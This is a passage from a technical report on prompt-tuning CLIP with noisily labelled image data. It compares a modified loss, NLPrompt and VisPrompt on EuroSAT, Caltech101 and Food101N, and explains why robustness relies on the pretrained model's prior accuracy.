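On EuroSAT, most of the final accuracy came from training on the noisy labels. CLIP was initially poor at classifying satellite images, and training added 50 points under uniform noise and 27 under pair flips. On Stanford Cars and Caltech101, training with pair flips reduced CLIP's accuracy below its starting level. The modified loss, which suppresses large updates from labels that are probably wrong, prevented this. NLPrompt, a 2025 method that selects examples with trustworthy labels, also performed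 well with 40% pair flips, averaging 77.7% across nine datasets, about 1.5 points below the modified loss.

At 80% pair flips, far past the tipping point, a network that learned the most common label would be wrong almost every time. Ordinary prompt training on Caltech101 fell to 10.5% accuracy at this noise level. The modified loss reached 80.7% and NLPrompt 80.3%, but CLIP had scored 81.4% before training. Both methods largely preserved CLIP's original accuracy and gained nothing from the labels. They resist label errors by relying on the pretrained network over the labels, which works only when that network is mostly right.

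Pretraining also doesn't remove the need for enough labels. In *Seeing is Believing*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP with VisPrompt, which adjusts the prompt to each image's content. With 75% uniform noise on EuroSAT, accuracy was 19.4% with one training image per class and 36.4% with 16. Li and colleagues reached 76.0% with ordinary prompt training on the whole training set, even at 80% noise. At 75% noise, 16 images per class have on average four correct labels and 1.3 of each wrong one, so a wrong label can easily outnumber the correct one by chance. This is very unlikely with over a thousand images per class. The two studies used different versions of CLIP, but Geng and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by less than one point at a low noise rate.

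Geng and colleagues also tested real web labels with Food101N, a collection of food photographs in which about 20% of the labels are wrong. VisPrompt reached 79.2% accuracy, NLPrompt 76.5% and ordinary prompt training 69.5%. The gap of almost ten points suggests that the training method matters for natural errors too. But without CLIP's accuracy on the same test before training, we can't tell whether the better methods learned more from the labels or just preserved more of CLIP's original ability.
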